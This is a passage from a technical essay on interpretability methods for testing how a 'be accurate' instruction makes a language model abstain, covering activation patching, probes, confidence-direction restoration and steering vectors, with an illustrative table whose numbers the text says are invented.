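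Patching only the last token of the prompt is simpler, but it can miss a real effect. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave models prompts whose examples either demonstrated a task correctly or had shuffled answers. They copied the last token's activations from the run with correct examples into the run with shuffled answers. Doing this at one layer had less than 2% of the effect of doing it at that layer and every later one.

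The larger effect from copying more layers is partly automatic, because copying the final layer also copies the output. The experimenter should add layers gradually and record where the effect appears. If copying one layer has no effect, that layer may still represent the instruction, because later layers can attend to the original prompt.

### Which direction does it follow?

The experimenter can also ask what kind of change the instruction makes. Let Δ be the average difference between the "be accurate" and neutral runs at the token where the model decides. Three reference directions would come from other runs. The first runs from sure to unsure answers, when the model has no option to abstain. The second runs from giving an answer to withholding it, at similar levels of confidence. The third runs from plain to hedged versions of the same answer, which avoids the mixture of hedging and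 refusal in the direction that Ji and colleagues used. A regression then divides Δ among them:

Δ = a × (doubt direction) + b × (abstention direction) + c × (hedging direction) + remainder

Δ should be fitted to both directions together, because they overlap and comparing it with each one separately can mislead. Suppose the doubt and abstention directions have a cosine similarity of .8, and Δ is exactly the abstention direction. Δ then has a cosine of .8 with the doubt direction, which looks like strong evidence of lower confidence. Fitting both together gives a = 0 for doubt and b = 1 for abstention. But at that overlap, random errors in a and b are about 1.7 times as large as they would be for perpendicular directions.

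Even a clear result along the abstention direction would not show whether "be accurate" raises the model's confidence threshold or makes it more reluctant to answer any question, because both push towards abstention. They differ only in which answers the model withholds. Comparing Δ with the difference between the 90% and 50% prompts, in a model that follows those numbers, would help distinguish them, because a close match would suggest that "be accurate" works like a stricter stated threshold.

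### What the five accounts predict

A further test can separate a higher threshold from lower confidence. In the "be accurate" run, the experimenter restores the confidence signal to its value in the neutral run and leaves everything else as it is:

h′ = h_accurate + ((h_neutral − h_accurate) · u) u

Here u is the confidence direction, scaled to length 1. This repair should undo the rise in abstention if the instruction works by lowering confidence, and should make no difference if it works by raising the threshold.

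All the numbers in this example are invented. In the neutral run, the model has a threshold of .55 and an average confidence of .70 in its 1,000 fixed answers. It withholds the 300 answers below the threshold. Of the rest, 200 have a confidence between .55 and .75 (the middle group) and 500 are above .75 (the high group).

| Effect of "be accurate" | Middle group withheld | High group withheld | Total withheld | Average confidence | Total withheld after restoring confidence |
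|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rises to .75 | 100% | 0% | 50% | .70 | 50% |
| Answers improve | 0% | 0% | 30% | .70 | 30% |
| Confidence drops by .2 | 100% | 0% | 50% | .50 | 30% |
| Reluctance unrelated to confidence | 29% | 29% | 50% | .70 | 50% |
| Only the wording changes | 0% | 0% | 30% | .70 | 30% |

If "be accurate" only improves the model's answers, or only changes their wording, it should have no effect here, because the model can only give or withhold a fixed answer. Letting the model write its own answers would distinguish these two accounts. Better answers might raise accuracy from 62% to 68% when the model has to answer every question, whereas a change in wording alone would leave accuracy at 62% and raise the share of hedged answers, perhaps from 10% to 60%.

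Real results would be less clear-cut, because models switch from answering to abstaining gradually and an instruction may have several effects at once. If restoring confidence lowered total abstention from 50% to 42%, about 8 of the 20 extra percentage points would have come through lower confidence. This estimate would be more informative than the mediation analysis by Kumaran and colleagues, because their measure of confidence included the probability of abstaining. But it depends on having found the confidence signal that the model actually uses.

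### Readable but unused

A probe can read information that has no influence on a model's behaviour. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested this in six Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and public copies from many stages of training. Probes could read the target information almost perfectly from the earliest stage tested. Xun then steered the models along the directions the probes used and compared the effect with that of steering along random directions. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage, the two effects did not clearly differ. In four of the other five, steering along the probes' directions made the models' answers worse.

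The edits may have been too weak in some cases. The activations' natural spread along the probe's direction grew up to 57-fold with training and model size, so an edit of fixed size became relatively smaller. Without steering, Rubin and colleagues found a similar gap between what a probe could detect and what the model could report. Early in the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, a probe identified which sentence they had disturbed 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were no better than chance. By the end of training, the model was right 89.6% of the time and the probe 99.1%.

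If a probe shows the same confidence with and without "be accurate", the threshold hasn't necessarily moved. Before concluding that it has, the experimenter has to steer along the probe's direction in the neutral run. If that doesn't change how often the model abstains, the probe is probably measuring something the decision doesn't depend on, and the signal that matters may have fallen undetected. Restoring the wrong signal would also leave the abstention rate unchanged, which the experimenter could mistake for a higher threshold.

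### Steering that imitates the instruction

Steering results can also be misleading, because adding a vector may make a model abstain just as "be accurate" does, even if the instruction works through a different mechanism.

Shih and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in two tasks, changing verbs to the past tense in a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish in a Llama model. Steering had 54% as much effect in the Qwen model, and 82% as much in the Llama model, as copying over the correct prompt's activations at all the later layers. But the steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the change the correct prompt normally made at that layer, and steering had almost no effect when the vectors were scaled to the length of that change.

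The experimenter should therefore test the vector for "be accurate" in the same way, adding it at the size of the difference the instruction makes. Its effect should be compared with the effects of random vectors and of vectors for other instructions, such as "be brief", at the same size. The comparison with other instructions matters because the Qwen model responded to several structured directions, not just the one for its task, though the Llama model was more selective.

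Another of their experiments suggests a stricter test. They trained models to track a state that changed with each move in a sequence, then edited the state inside the network without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the edited state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match. The edit had evidently altered a value that the model went on to use, not just pushed it towards a particular answer.

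For a confidence threshold, the equivalent of the next move is the model's confidence in each answer. If the vector for "be accurate" raises the threshold, adding it should make the model withhold answers in the middle group but still give those in the high group. If the experimenter also increases the model's confidence in a middle-group answer, the model should give that answer again. A vector that makes the model withhold answers from both groups equally would increase abstention, but not by raising the threshold.
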